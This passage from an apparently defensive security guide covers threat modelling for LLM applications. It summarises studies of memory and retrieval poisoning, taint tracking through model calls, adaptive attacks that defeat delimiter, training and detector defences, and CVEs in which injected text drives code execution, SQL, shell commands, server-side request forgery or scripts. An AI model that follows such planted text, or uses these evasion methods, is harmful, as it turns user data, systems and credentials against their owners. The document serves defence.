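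The same applies to the filename that a retriever prints above a passage, and to error messages. If a tool fails with "No customer found with the name" followed by whatever somebody typed, a framework that returns errors to the model also returns that person's text. Because the developer wrote the first half of the message, they might reasonably think of it all as the program's own text.

### Delayed taint

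Stored memory and conversation state enter through the checkpointer, the store, or a separate memory system that extracts facts from a conversation, rewrites them and saves them. They allow delayed taint, in which an attacker's text enters the program in one session and the program reads it as trusted in a later one.

Rewriting text as a memory makes it look trustworthy. In the first session, a cautious model could ignore an instruction inside a document. *MemHarmBench* (2026) describes how an agent may save such an instruction as a rule or preference and apply it after the original content is gone. Suppose the shop adds a memory system, and a customer uploads a receipt from an outside seller. The receipt says where this customer likes refunds to go, and the assistant saves that as a preference. When the customer asks for a refund a month later, the assistant reads the preference from the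 shop's own memory store, with no sign that it came from the seller.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, compare this with stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker saves a script on a website and other visitors' browsers run it later. They tested 486 cases on an agent with memory, files and tools. In each, the agent received an attacker's request, the session ended, and the researchers deleted the conversation but kept whatever the agent had stored. A new session then began with a harmless request. The success rate is the product of three proportions:

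```
success = (written to storage) × (of those, loaded later) × (of those, acted on)
```

The attacks succeeded in 41.9% of cases on average across five models, which were vulnerable at different stages. In the online-shopping tests, GLM-5.1 wrote only 37.0% of the attacks to storage but acted on every one that it later loaded. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 96.3% to storage but acted on only 39.6% of those it loaded. Attacks that planted false facts succeeded 73.6% of the time, compared with 6.8% for attempts to change the agent's preferences.

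Stored text always reached the later context when the agent loaded it automatically, but got there about half the time when the agent had to search for it. Real agents use both methods. According to *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), the Hermes agent puts its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool.

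In Xie and colleagues' tests, the attacker's request opened the first session, so the results apply most directly to programs where one person's session can affect another's. The support assistant saves each conversation under the customer's own identifier, which should keep a hostile customer's words out of other customers' conversations. That separation disappears if the shop adds a memory that all customers share. MINJA, an earlier attack, targeted this kind of shared memory using only ordinary queries. Its developers claimed to get their text into memory more than 95% of the time, but *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that they tested it mostly under idealised conditions.

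### How often retrieval poisoning works

In retrieval poisoning, an attacker adds a document to the collection that a retriever searches. *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a system built with LangChain and FAISS, a vector search library. The attacker could add one document per target question but could not change existing documents, and knew nothing about the retriever or the model that would answer.

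The poisoned documents contain no commands, so a filter that looks for instructions would find none. Each document reads like news of a correction. It acknowledges the accepted answer, describes invented events that overturned it, and names several authorities that supposedly now support the attacker's answer. In one example, newly catalogued studio contracts supposedly show that a different actor played a film role.

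Lu and colleagues tested four small open models (two 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B) on 100 questions from each of three public datasets. The models gave the attacker's answer to 61% to 91% of the questions, depending on the dataset and model.

Those rates probably overstate the danger to a large collection. The Natural Questions dataset has about 2.7 million documents, but the main experiment indexed only 115 to 127 genuine passages from it, alongside 100 poisoned ones. The lowest rates, 61% to 63%, came from the dataset with the most genuine passages, 9,139, although its questions also differed. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) cites a reproduction of an older attack, PoisonedRAG, in which the attack succeeded less often as the collection grew from tens of documents to more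 than a thousand.

Ordinary processing can also weaken an attack. A text splitter may separate the part of a document that matches the question from the part that contains the false answer. Many systems also use a reranker, a second model that reorders the retrieved passages by how well they answer the question. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the similarity score of a poisoned document's best passage with the score of the whole document. With the smallest passages tested, three existing attacks kept a median of only 30% to 34% of the original score. Nie and colleagues then designed an attack to withstand splitting by putting a complete false answer in every passage, and it kept 81%.

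Because ToxicRAG used small open models, it also leaves open how newer commercial models behave. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that a poisoning attack succeeded in 46.7% of tests on GPT-5.3, 60% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 93.3% on Llama 4. Each model was tested only 15 times, so one result changes its rate by almost seven percentage points. Successful attacks were not always harmful, and only 6.7% of the Claude tests led to a safety violation. Zhurekbay and colleagues compared five attacks on eight models and found that none was the strongest on every model. Their own attack needs one document of at most 100 words, which would fit in a large delivery-note field.

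### How often memory poisoning works

*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tests an attacker who controls a single tool result but cannot change the system prompt, the user's requests, the memory system or any later tool result. The researchers appended one poisoned text to a tool result in the first session, then had the agent, running on GPT-5.6-Luna, carry on with ordinary tasks. Each run had between 3 and 35 sessions in one area (office, travel, banking or Slack).

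The table gives the share of runs in which the agent carried out the attacker's goal at least once in a later session. For the right-hand column, another model had revised the poisoned text through trial runs against the same memory system.

| Memory system | Unrevised text | Revised text |
|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 45.7% | 71.0% |
| Memora | 38.7% | 66.7% |
| Graphiti | 24.7% | 30.1% |
| Letta | 16.7% | 50.5% |
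| Mem0 | 14.5% | 39.8% |

Four of the five systems stored some form of the attacker's unrevised text in about 98% of runs or more. Only Mem0, which uses a model to extract facts before saving, often lost it. The systems varied much more in what they later returned. In one banking run, Graphiti stored the attacker's text word for word, but its search returned a list of extracted facts that left the text out. A team that inspected only the database would overestimate the risk in that case.

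The poisoned text also spread. When an agent acted on it, the memory system could save a record of that session, creating a second poisoned entry that would remain even if the original were deleted. With revised text in A-MEM, about 63% of later retrievals that contained poison included at least one of these new entries.

A long harmless history weakened the attack considerably. Yang and colleagues filled the memory with about 50 earlier conversations and mixed tasks from all four areas. The agent then carried out the attacker's goal in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and in none with Letta. The chance of it doing so over a whole run still reached 45.2% with Memora. A new customer has little history, so the results from an initially empty memory are more relevant to their first weeks with an assistant.

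*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik et al., 2026) tested an attacker who controls one document that the user shares with an assistant but cannot access the memory store. The attacker tries to plant a false memory about the user. When the models managed their own memory, GPT-5.5 saved 99.8% of false memories meant to affect conversation, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved 64.2%. For false memories meant to trigger actions, the figures were 91.5% and 6.5% respectively.

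A planted memory affects a later conversation only if it is retrieved and used. Pulipaka and colleagues also combined the rates for saving, retrieving and using a memory, with a separate model choosing which memories to retrieve. When the later conversation was on a related topic, the complete attack worked in 41.0% to 73.9% of tests on conversation, depending on the model, and in 3.0% to 66.0% of tests on actions. On unrelated topics, the success rate never exceeded 5%. The attack can still be useful despite this limit because a false memory about refunds, for example, only needs to be retrieved when the customer asks for one.

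### The source inventory

A team records the results of the writer test in a source inventory, with one row for each field or other text that has its own set of writers.

| Column | What to record |
|---|---|
| Writer | Everyone who can write the text, traced back through imports and copies. For text that a model wrote, include the writers of whatever that model read. |
| Authentication | How the program checks the writer's identity, and whether a record of that identity stays with the text. |
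| Entry component | The loader, retriever, tool, MCP client, template or memory system that puts the text into the context. |
| Persistence | How long the text and any copies last, and whose later sessions can load them. |
| Fields reaching the context | The exact fields that the component passes to the model, including names, paths and error text. |

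## How taint passes through a model call

Once the source inventory shows what attackers can write into the context, the team has to decide which of the model's outputs to treat as tainted. Xu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Crossing the NL/PL Divide*, write a model call as a single formula:

```
o = M(T[p1, ..., pn])
```

T is the prompt template, p1 to pn are the values that fill its placeholders, M is the model and o is the output. On line 4 of the support assistant, the template is "One SQL query that answers:", the only value is the question, and the output is a database query. The call on line 11 has many more values, because a threat model should count everything the program adds to the context at run time.

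### Two extreme summaries

An analyst can write one data-flow summary for an ordinary library function and reuse it for every call. This doesn't work for a model, because the prompt template changes how the input affects the output. Suppose a customer's complaint is inserted into several templates. "Translate this into French" preserves its meaning, while "Rate the customer's anger from 1 to 5" reduces it to a digit. "Write a SQL query that finds the order mentioned here" turns part of it into code. The model may also ignore the complaint.

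Without a summary for each model call, a tracker can only apply one rule to all calls. Conservative merge taints the output whenever any input is tainted, so it never misses a flow, but it reports spurious flows from inputs that the output did not use. Truncation marks every output as clean, so it reports no spurious flows but misses all the true ones.

A team can end up with truncation without choosing it. According to Xu, Meng and colleagues, established analysis tools such as CodeQL and Semgrep do not recognise a model's reply as a taint source. A team that ran one of these tools on the support assistant might therefore get no warning about line 5, where the database runs whatever query the model wrote.

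### PRISM: labels for what the model did with an input

Xu, Meng and colleagues propose PRISM, a method that produces a separate summary for each placeholder in each call. Language models read the placeholder's value, the finished prompt and the output, and label how the value relates to the output, without looking inside the model being called. The labels cover five levels of information preservation. In the table, the input is a customer's complaint about a torn rain jacket.

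| Level | Name | Example of an output |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | Lexical preservation | A reply that repeats the customer's phrase "torn along the left sleeve" |
| L3 | Semantic preservation | The same complaint in different words |
| L2 | Compressed | One sentence that summarises a page of complaint |
| L1 | Signal extraction | "4", as an anger score |
| L0 | Blocked or absent | A reply about opening hours with no trace of the complaint |

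PRISM also distinguishes three output forms: natural language, structured formats such as JSON, and executable output such as code or SQL. A complaint is usually harmless when the model summarises it for staff, but it can change what a database does when the model rewrites it as SQL. In the first version of the paper, 20 of the 21 test cases labelled as program code were true flows to a dangerous operation, compared with 1 of the 43 labelled as general summaries.

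The current version has 25 labels for more specific behaviour, such as translation, a yes-or-no decision or the repetition of keywords, and one placeholder can have several. Four labels mean that the value did not get through: the model ignored it, lacked the context to use it, lacked the capability to use it, or refused the request. If L(p) is the set of labels for placeholder p and N is the set of those four, PRISM's rules are:

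```
reaches(p, o) = L(p) contains at least one label outside N
tainted(o)    = some p has tainted(p) and reaches(p, o)
```

The first line is the reachability predicate, and the second is the taint rule. The output is tainted if even one tainted value reaches it.

Xu, Meng and colleagues built the labels from 8,119 placeholder-output pairs in open-source Python programs. Human and model labels agreed with a kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They tested individual calls and left chains to future work, though they expect the same labelling to work at each step. The support assistant's delivery question takes four model calls, so an error in an early summary would carry over into the later ones.

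### What the PRISM scores measure

The security test used 353 placeholder-sink pairs from programs that contained dangerous operations, such as running code or SQL. For each pair, reviewers decided whether an attacker who fully controlled the placeholder could influence content that reached the sink through the model. They found 110 true flows.

Tainting everything reports all 353 pairs, so its precision, the share of reported flows that are true, is 110/353, or 31.2%. Its recall, the share of true flows that it reports, is 100%. The F1 score combines the two and comes to 47.5%. The best baseline was a language model that judged the code without PRISM's labels, and it scored 62.8%. PRISM scored 81.7%. In its results with GPT-5.5, it found 103 true flows, reported 39 false ones and missed 7:

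```
precision = 103 / (103 + 39)               = 72.5%
recall    = 103 / (103 + 7)                = 93.6%
F1        = 2 × 103 / (2 × 103 + 39 + 7)   = 81.7%
```

The paper's error analysis instead gives 17 false positives and 17 misses. Those counts would mean 93 true positives and an F1 of 84.5%, which match none of the paper's rows of results. The counts of 39 false positives and 7 misses are better to use because they reproduce the headline score. The discrepancy matters to a security team because 7 misses are 6% of the true flows, while 17 would be 15%.

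The first version of the paper reported an F1 of 92.3%, also on 353 pairs with 110 true flows, but used an earlier set of 24 labels and a different arrangement of models. It had 2 false positives and 14 misses. The current version's F1 is ten points lower, which suggests that the score depends heavily on the set-up. However, with GPT-5.5 it misses half as many flows, which many security teams would prefer.

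Both scores also depend on more than the accuracy of the labels, because a flow in this test runs from the placeholder to the output and then from the output to the sink. In the first version, PRISM used the labels to discard inputs that the model had not used, then used another model to check whether the surrounding code carried the output to the sink. The labels alone cut the false positives from 243 to 204 and raised precision only to 34.6%. The second step removed nearly all the rest. Most of the false alarms from tainting everything were therefore outputs that never reached the sink, which a team can detect by tracing ordinary code.

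A second experiment in the current version also suggests that the labels remove little. Xu, Meng and colleagues used them to shorten backward slices, the lines of code that may influence a chosen point in a program. Dropping the code behind ignored placeholders shortened the slice by an average of 1.1% across all 295 files, and by an average of 23.1% in the 14 files where it removed anything.

### Sightline: reading the model's attention

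Labelling every call with another model is slow. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that each labelling model uses about 10,400 tokens and 13 seconds per placeholder. The tool it presents, also called Sightline, replaces labelling at run time with a measurement inside the model. Two of the tool's developers also worked on PRISM, and its reference labels follow PRISM's procedure, so agreement between Sightline and PRISM is not independent confirmation.

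Sightline relies on the structure of the transformer, the design behind most current language models. A transformer processes each token at its own position, through many layers. Attention is the only operation that moves information between positions. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head gives the earlier positions weights that determine how much it takes from them. The reading of a placeholder by one head at one position is the sum of the weights on the placeholder's tokens:

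```
reading(S) = sum of a_i for every token i in placeholder S
```

Xu, Li and colleagues prove that, to first order, a small change to a placeholder can affect the output only if a chain of such weights leads from the placeholder to the output.

Sightline feeds the full prompt and output of a recorded call back into the model and collects the readings from every head in one forward pass, which is a single run of the tokens through the layers. In the tests, this pass took a median of 0.12 to 0.20 seconds per call.

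Readings in real calls are almost never exactly zero, so the tool has to interpret small and large readings, and neither is conclusive. A head can put most of its weight on a delimiter and pass nothing from it to the output. A placeholder that gets very little weight can still decide the output, because its own content helps set the weight. In one proof, a head puts a weight of about two billionths on a number when that number is -1. When the number is 1, the weight is almost 1 and the output changes, which a measurement taken at -1 would not reveal. Similarly, a test run of ordinary code doesn't show what a skipped branch would have done.

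In the data, each of the 11,746 true flows in Qwen3-8B had a reading of at least 1% in at least 11 of the model's 1,152 attention heads. This is encouraging for ordinary inputs, but none of these inputs was written to keep attention readings low.

The size of a measurement alone does not show whether the model used a placeholder, so Sightline learns from labelled calls which measurements indicate use. It applies logistic regression to 3,456 measurements per placeholder in Qwen3-8B, multiplying each by a positive or negative weight and adding the results. If the total is above a threshold, Sightline reports a flow. Otherwise it prunes the placeholder, so the placeholder's taint does not pass to the output.

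### Calibration to a chosen miss rate

Calibration means choosing the threshold so that Sightline misses no more than a chosen share of true flows, written α. The procedure for α = 1% and 1,000 repository families, each consisting of a code repository and its forks, is:

1. Pick one true flow at random from each family, by first picking a call site (a place in the code that calls a model) and then one of its flows.
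2. Compute Sightline's score for each of the 1,000 flows and sort the scores.
3. Take k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋ = ⌊0.01 × 1,001⌋ = 10, and set the threshold to the tenth-lowest score.

Suppose a new family is exchangeable with the 1,000 calibration families, meaning that swapping it with any of them would not change the probabilities. Then the chance that its flow scores below the threshold is at most 10/1,001, or just under 1%. This guarantee requires no assumption about how the model works and holds for any score, even a useless one. But with a poor score, the threshold has to be so low that the tool prunes almost nothing.

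Xu, Li and colleagues tested Sightline on 2,103 repository families not seen in training, using four open models with roughly 2 to 8 billion parameters. Between 12% and 14% of placeholders did not reach the output. At a miss rate of about 1%, Sightline pruned 43.9% to 65.6% of the spurious flows from these placeholders, depending on the model. This was 1.6 to 2.6 times as many as the best competing method pruned. After calibration on a different collection of repositories, Sightline pruned 43.8% to 60.1%, and its miss rate was still about 1%.

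Despite these percentages, Sightline would remove less than a tenth of the taints in a typical program, even in the best of the four results. Out of 1,000 tainted placeholders, about 130 would not reach the output. Sightline would correctly prune about 85 of those and wrongly prune about 9 of the 870 that would reach it.

Sightline does well when the same text enters the context more than once. This matters for LLM frameworks because a customer's words might appear in both a retrieved PDF and the saved conversation. A method that deletes one copy and checks whether the output changes can wrongly conclude that the text had no effect, because the other copy is still there. With two extra copies inserted, this deletion method ranked the real source above an unrelated passage in 54.0% to 68.8% of comparisons, where 50% is chance. Sightline did so in at least 99.0%.

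Commercial models generally don't expose their attention, but an open model can be run on the recorded prompt and output and its attention used instead. Qwen3-8B's attention was about as accurate for this as the other three models' own attention. However, those three were small open models treated as closed for the experiment, so the result doesn't show how well an 8-billion-parameter model can stand in for a much larger commercial one.

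### The agent experiment

Xu, Li and colleagues also tested Sightline on a Qwen3-8B agent under attack. They replayed recorded episodes from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool results contain prompt injections. The comparison covered 120 tool-call turns and 517 input-call pairs. Conservative merge gives each call the labels of everything in the context, so after an agent reads one untrusted document, all its calls soon have untrusted labels.

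Sightline, calibrated to a 5% miss rate, removed 50.0% of the labels that came from inputs the calls had not used. The next best method removed 38.3%, and none of the other six removed more than 15.7%. The researchers then applied a policy that blocks any call with side effects if it carries an untrusted label, and it blocked all 34 calls that carried out an attack.

Even a perfect result on 34 calls is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 8%. Also, the attackers in the benchmark were trying to steer the agent, not to evade Sightline, and the calibration episodes contained the same kind of attack as the test episodes.

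### When an attacker chooses the input

PRISM and Sightline both determine whether an output used an input. Threat modelling requires knowing whether any value an attacker could supply would affect the output.

Suppose the shop runs PRISM on a month of ordinary conversations. Customers ask when their orders will arrive, `find_order` returns rows that include delivery notes, and the replies give the date without using the notes. PRISM would correctly label the notes as ignored. But it would be unsafe for the shop to then treat delivery notes as harmless in this call, because any customer can put instructions in them.

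PRISM's test gives a rough idea of this gap. Xu, Meng and colleagues labelled the calls using plausible values that a model inferred from the code, whereas the reviewers assumed full attacker control. Of the 30 pairs labelled "Ignored", 4 were true flows. The sample is small, and some of the four may also have had a label that preserved the taint. Xu, Meng and colleagues acknowledge that PRISM is only as sound as its labels, and they offer measured error rates instead of a proof because the model is opaque.

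They also tested PRISM on six real prompt-injection flaws in OpenClaw, the personal assistant whose system prompt included the name of its working directory. PRISM flagged all six before the repairs and none afterwards, when the model ignored the attacker's text in five cases and refused in the sixth. But each result describes how a model responded to one attack. OpenClaw's repair to the directory path still lets ordinary words through, so treating the repaired flow as clean assumes that no better-worded directory name would work.

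The taint rule can also miss attacks that cause refusals, because PRISM treats a refusal as a sign that the input did not affect the reply. If a hostile passage in a PDF makes the model refuse every question about refunds, the rule can mark the reply as clean even though the attacker controlled the outcome.

Sightline avoids part of this problem if the program runs it on every live call, because it then measures the hostile delivery note itself. It doesn't give this protection if the team reuses results from old recordings of harmless notes.

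Its guarantee is still weak against an attacker. Xu, Li and colleagues state the exchangeability assumption, and their test on a second collection shows that the miss rate can hold when the programs change. But both collections consist of ordinary public code with plausible values, whereas an attacker could search for wording that changes the output while keeping Sightline's score low. The paper reports no attack designed to do this, so it doesn't show how hard the search would be. If an open model reads on behalf of a closed one, the attacker might also exploit differences between the two.

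The guarantee is also an average over call sites, and an attacker can look for the weak ones. In one analysis, Sightline was calibrated to miss 5% of flows in Qwen3-8B overall, but it missed 10.1% among the fifth of outputs where the model was most confident. Calibrating each fifth separately fixed that imbalance in the main test at the 1% setting, though Sightline then pruned slightly less. Separate calibration would not fix a weak spot that the team had not measured.

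### Why delimiters, training and detectors are not sanitizers

Marking untrusted passages with delimiters, using a model trained to prioritise the developer's instructions, and running an injection detector can each reduce the number of successful attacks, but none of them removes the taint. A sanitizer has to make the text safe for a particular sink whatever the attacker wrote, as a parameterised query does for a value in SQL, and these defences don't guarantee that.

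*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows the defence and keeps revising the attack against it. The automated attacks repeatedly proposed candidate texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, and used the best ones to produce the next batch. One version used a language model to suggest changes to the text, and another trained a model through reinforcement learning to write better attacks. More than 500 people also took part in a red-teaming competition.

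None of the 12 defences was robust. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most. Some of the 12 were designed to stop jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker, so the overall figure covers more than prompt injection.

Two prompt-level defences are spotlighting, which marks parts of the context with delimiters, and prompt sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Attack success rates were as low as 1% on AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, but exceeded 95% for both defences under the adaptive search. People in the competition also found 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. One successful approach presented the attacker's task as something the agent had to finish before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the user's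 request does not help against this, because the model does the attacker's task as a step towards that request.

Training a model to resist injections has a similar weakness. StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, train a model on example injections that the developers have to choose in advance, so an adaptive attacker can search for wording that the examples don't include. A detector adds another model for the attacker to get past, but the attacker can use its verdicts as feedback if they are visible.

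Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing budgets and did not try to measure how little computing a successful attack needs. Someone who can send a shop only one PDF and never sees the result is in a much weaker position. But a customer of the support assistant can upload a PDF, ask about it, read the reply and try again. The Nasr study also predates current models. In the more recent MemoryDojo tests, revising the poisoned text through trial runs made the attack succeed more often against all five memory systems. Those tests did not target these defences, but they show that an attacker still gains from revising the text against a newer model.

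Taint would pass through even a model that never followed instructions embedded in data. A PDF that gives an attacker's address as the contact address contains no command for a detector to find, but the model can still copy that address into the recipient field.

### The default rule

A threat model should assume conservative merge:

```
tainted(o) = tainted(p1) or tainted(p2) or ... or tainted(pn)
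```

If an attacker can write any part of a model call's context, every output of that call is tainted, including tool arguments and text that the program saves for later. This holds even if the context contains delimiters or has passed a detector, or if the model has ignored similar text before. In the support assistant, one passage retrieved from a customer's PDF taints the arguments of `send_email`, the reply on line 12, and the question that the model passes to `find_order`. The SQL that the second model writes from that question is therefore tainted too.

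The main objection to assuming that taint passes through a model call is the 31.2% precision in PRISM's test. However, most of those false alarms disappear when someone traces the output through ordinary code and finds it never reaches the sink. Only 12% to 14% of placeholders in Sightline's data failed to reach the output, so the assumption is usually correct even for harmless inputs.

Within that rule, PRISM and Sightline can still help a team decide what to review first. A team with 200 tainted flows can start with the ones where the model copies outside text into code or queries. Sightline may also help a running agent that conservative merge would stop, as long as the team can tolerate some misses and has tested it against people trying to cause them. A flow that either tool prunes should stay in the threat model at a lower priority.

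A team can relax the rule when the program limits what the output can be. If the shop asks for an anger score and its code accepts only whole numbers from 1 to 5, no text from the complaint can get through, and the score is safe to put in a database query or on a web page. But the customer may still be able to choose the number, so if the shop automatically offers refunds to anyone who scores 5, the score remains tainted for that decision.

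## Sinks: where model output can do harm

Tainted output does no harm until the program uses it. The next step is to list every operation that uses a model's output and work out what an attacker could make each one do. The check that prevents harm belongs immediately before the operation, because output may reach the operation by several routes and the exact action is settled only at that point.

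### What the recorded flaws look like

Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, looked for published vulnerabilities that an attacker can exploit only when a language model is involved. They searched three public databases for the 230 open-source components listed on Huntr, a platform that pays for reports of flaws in AI software. After removing duplicates, they had 2,888 vulnerabilities.

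Five security researchers then labelled each case independently. They identified what the attacker controls, retraced the path to the dangerous operation and decided whether the attack needs a model. They settled disagreements by discussion and left out those with too little evidence.

Only 41 vulnerabilities needed the model to trigger them. Another 75 were related to LLM software but were not triggered by the model, and an attacker could exploit some of these with an ordinary web request containing a crafted file path. The remaining 2,772 had nothing to do with LLMs. Ma and colleagues call the resulting dataset LiLCVE, where "LiL" stands for "LLM-in-the-loop". They sorted the 41 into five classes according to what the program does with the model's output.

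| Class | Cases | Where the support assistant has such a sink |
|---|---|---|
| Generated code or expressions | 20 | Nowhere yet, but a tool that calculates discounts could add one |
| Generated database queries | 7 | Line 5, where the database runs SQL that the model wrote |
| Tool actions | 7 | Line 11, when the agent loop calls `send_email` |
| Rendered output | 4 | Line 12, which shows the reply in the customer's browser |
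| Parsed or dispatched output | 3 | Inside the library or model server that turns a reply into a tool request |

Of the 41 flaws, 21 (51.2%) were critical, the highest standard severity rating. Even if the 41 were a random sample, the true share could be anywhere from about 37% to 66%. The comparison with other vulnerabilities is even less certain, because the paper contains two sets of figures. In the abstract, the critical share is 15.5 percentage points higher than for LLM-related flaws that need no model, and 30.3 points higher than for conventional flaws. In the body, the gaps are 28.8 and 35.1 points.

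The class sizes are a poor guide to how often each kind of harm occurs, because the 41 are not a random sample. Bounty hunters have good reason to look for flaws that are severe and easy to prove, such as those that let them run a command on someone else's server. If a shop's assistant approves bad refunds, the flaw would rarely get a CVE number, because it is in the shop's own program. The study also covers only open-source components, which excludes hosted products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot.

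A team that secures every use of model output but neglects file paths, logins and updates would leave most of the recorded flaws open. Even among the 116 flaws related to LLMs, nearly two thirds needed no model, and an earlier dataset that Ma and colleagues examined had only 11 model-dependent flaws out of 1,229. However, many of the 230 components are general machine-learning software, so the ratio of 41 to 2,888 does not predict what a review of the support assistant would find.

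### Generated code and expressions

A program that runs code written by a model gives whoever influenced the model some of the program's permissions. LangChain's math chain, an early component for answering arithmetic questions, put the user's question into a template that asked for Python code, then ran the model's reply. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how an attacker could ask the model to repeat supplied code instead of solving a problem, and the chain would then run that code. The template was supposed to limit replies to mathematics, but nothing enforced this.

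The flaw, CVE-2023-29374, has a severity of 9.8 out of 10 and affects LangChain versions up to 0.0.131, according to MITRE (2023). LangChain later removed the chain from its core library, along with two others that NVIDIA had attacked. NVIDIA used a model from 2022, but a newer model might also comply, because repeating a piece of code is an ordinary request.

The same mistake is harder to notice when the code is one field in a larger record. In Langroid, another Python framework, an agent's model fills in a query plan whose `dataframe_calc` field holds a calculation to run on a table. Langroid passed that field to the `eval()` function of pandas, a data-analysis library, so an attacker who influenced the field might run commands on the host. A schema would not have helped, because the malicious expression is a valid string.

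According to NVD's *CVE-2025-46725 Detail*, Langroid 0.53.15 fixed the vulnerability by sanitizing input against "the most common attack vectors" and adding warnings to the documentation. Less common attacks may therefore still work. The same release fixed the same pattern in a second Langroid agent, which OSV (2025) lists separately as CVE-2025-46724, so CVE counts depend partly on how maintainers divide up their reports.

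The right check before evaluating an expression is a parser that accepts only what the feature needs:

```
tree = parse(expression)
for part in tree:
    if part.kind not in {"number", "column", "+", "-", "*", "/"}:
        reject()
```

This list leaves out function calls, which could reach the operating system, and exponentiation, because computing an enormous power can tie up the server. If a feature needs arbitrary code, such a list won't work, and the team has to assume that an attacker's code will run. The team therefore has to run the code in an isolated environment with no network access and none of the shop's credentials.

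### Generated database queries

Parameterised queries do not protect line 5 of the support assistant, because the model writes the query's structure as well as its values. Searching the customer's message for SQL does not help much either. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) gives the example of a visitor who asks in plain English for the contents of the users table, leaving the model to write the SQL.

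LlamaIndex ran model-written queries directly in SQLite (CVE-2024-12911). An attacker could create files on the server with SQLite's ATTACH command, which attaches another database file. Ma and colleagues tested whether coding agents could repair this flaw. One agent's fix rejected any query containing certain words, which also blocked harmless queries where a name included "attach".

LlamaIndex's developers instead used SQLite's authorizer, a function that SQLite calls while preparing a query to allow or deny each action the query would take. It denies attaching a file and allows ordinary reads, whatever words the query contains.

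An authorizer that allows all reads would still let one customer read another's orders. The shop could avoid this by having the model supply only an order number, while the program writes the query and takes the customer's identity from the login:

```
orders_db.run("SELECT status FROM orders WHERE id = ? AND customer = ?",
              model_order_id, logged_in_customer.id)
```

The assistant can then answer fewer kinds of question. If the shop wants to keep free-form queries, it can limit the database connection to reading a view that contains only the current customer's rows.

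### Tool actions

An attacker may have influenced both the tool name and the arguments in a model's tool request, even though the framework receives them as a structured record. For example, aws-mcp-server, an MCP server for running Amazon Web Services (AWS) commands, built an operating-system command from text that the model supplied (CVE-2025-5277).

The server often runs on a developer's own machine, where a stranger cannot reach it. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a way around this, based on a demonstration by the security company Snyk:

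1. The attacker hides instructions in a file of a code project.
2. A developer adds the file to a coding assistant's context and asks for a list of the company's storage buckets.
3. The model requests the right tool, but appends the attacker's command to the legitimate one.
4. The MCP server passes the whole string to the operating system, which runs both commands.

The server could start the AWS program directly with a list of arguments, instead of passing a string to a shell. A second command in the input would then be treated as an argument and not run. This would not stop a well-formed but harmful request, such as one to delete a bucket, so the tool also needs a list of permitted operations. Similarly, `send_email` needs a check that the recipient is the address on the customer's account.

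Tools that fetch web addresses are dangerous because they make requests from inside the company's network. This weakness, known as server-side request forgery, also existed in LangChain's early API chain (CVE-2023-32786).

To study this kind of attack, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian built TicketOracle, a concert-ticket assistant with a tool that fetches any address. Its administration pages accept connections only from the same machine, so the assistant can open pages that an outsider cannot. In one attack scenario, the assistant fetches an address that deletes a user's account and returns an empty page. The assistant then reports an empty response, and the conversation doesn't show that the account was deleted.

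A hardened version of TicketOracle lists the permitted addresses in the system prompt. One attack plants a fake policy update in a concert review to make it look as if an internal address is now on the list. The seven models tested varied substantially in susceptibility.

A list of allowed addresses is safer in the program's code, where text in the context cannot change it. It is better still for the model to supply an event number and the program to build the address. A tool that must fetch arbitrary addresses should check which machine each name leads to before connecting, and again after every redirect.

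### Rendered output

Line 12 turns the model's reply into part of a web page. If the reply can contain HTML, it may include a script that runs with the customer's session. ChuanhuChatGPT, a web interface for chat models, displayed messages with HTML sanitisation switched off, which allowed stored cross-site scripting (CVE-2024-3402).

An attacker can inject a script without typing any HTML. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an attack on DeepSeek's chat site in which the attacker asked the model to decode a piece of encoded text. The script first appeared in the reply, so a filter checking the prompt for HTML would have missed it.

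A coding agent's attempt to repair ChuanhuChatGPT shows why it matters where a program sanitises HTML. The agent added escaping to the code that converts ordinary messages, but that code returned early for any message that already had the program's own HTML wrapper, so those messages weren't escaped. The developers' repair restored sanitisation in the final display component, which every message passes through.

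Ma and colleagues tested 20 combinations of coding agents and models, which on average repaired 25.8% of the model-dependent flaws. Fifteen of the combinations repaired none of the rendering flaws, but there were at most four per combination, so this result is only suggestive. The most common failure was a patch that kept the feature working but blocked only part of the attack. This accounted for 27% to 44% of unsuccessful repairs, depending on the agent.

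### Parsed and dispatched output

Some programs run model output as code when the developer only meant to read it. vLLM, a program for running open models on a server, converts a model's raw reply into a tool name and arguments. One of its parsers, written for Qwen3-Coder, used Python's `eval()` for this (CVE-2025-9141). OSV (2026) lists three conditions for reaching that code:

- The operator has enabled tool calling.
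- The operator has selected the Qwen3-Coder parser.
- The argument's type is missing or unfamiliar to the parser.

According to CIRCL's *GHSA-79J6-G2M3-JGFW* (2025), any authenticated user could exploit the flaw by getting the model to put code in a tool argument. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-9141* rates the flaw as important rather than critical because the attacker needs valid credentials. That rating may be too low for an application like the support assistant, which would hold the credentials itself. A stranger's PDF could influence the tool arguments without the stranger logging in to the model server.

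Asking a person to approve each tool call would not stop this attack, because the code runs while the server is still reading the request, before the application has a tool call to show them.

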